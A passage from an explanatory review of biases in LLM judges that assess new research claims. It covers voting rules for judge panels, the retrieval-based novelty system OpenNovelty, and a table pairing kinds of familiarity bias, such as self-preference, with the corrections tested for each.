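A panel could use disagreement differently, by sending a claim to an expert if even one judge accepts it. In the earlier example, three independent judges each accept a correct new result with a probability of 0.6. This rule would raise the chance that such a result reaches the expert from 64.8% under a majority vote to 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. But the expert would have more to read. If each judge accepts an incorrect result with a probability of 0.2, 48.8% of incorrect results would reach the expert, compared with 10.4% under a majority vote. The benefit would be smaller if the judges made the same mistakes, and none of these studies tested the rule.

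### Finding earlier work

An LLM judge can't reliably tell whether an idea is new if it relies only on its training, because it may fail to recall an earlier paper or may never have been trained on it. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that identifies a paper's claimed contributions, retrieves related papers and compares each contribution with their full text. It then writes a report that quotes the retrieved papers, so a reader can check whether an earlier one contains the same idea.

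Its developers ran the system on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They found that it could identify closely related papers, including some the authors may have overlooked. This shows that the search can be useful, but not how often the system's conclusions about novelty are right.

Retrieval helps a judge tell only whether a claim is new, not whether it is correct. It might even make the judge less likely to accept a correct new claim. In 1982, a search for work on ulcers would have returned many papers about acid. Those papers would have shown that Marshall's idea was unusual, but a judge could easily have treated them as evidence against it. A system that uses retrieval should therefore assess novelty and correctness separately.

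### Which method suits which kind of familiarity

The table matches each kind of familiarity with the correction that has the best direct evidence.

| What is familiar | Correction | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable wording | Examples of the judge's past mistakes, with human scores | Two older judges that received the data they needed |
| A well-known claim or name | PopDebias, when fame is misleading | Models answering questions with known answers |
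| A claim that agrees with the judge's knowledge | A strong reasoning model with a reference answer | Known facts and false replacements for them |
| The judge's own output or style | Separate criteria, or UDA when several judges are available | Four judges with strong self-preference, and rankings of ten chatbots |

Using a judge from another model family also avoids direct self-preference, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the models share. Corrections for length and jargon don't belong to any one row, because either can make a correct answer lose whether or not its claim is familiar.

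The largest gap is in the third row. None of these methods corrects a judge that has no reference answer and wrongly believes a new claim is false. Formal proofs can replace the judge for only a few claims. In the second row, nobody has shown that PopDebias works on a judge.

It is also unclear how well the corrections work together. Chain of thought helped GPT-4o follow plausible references that contradicted its knowledge, but it often increased self-preference in Qwen judges. Anyone who adds chain of thought to fix one of these biases therefore needs to measure the other again.
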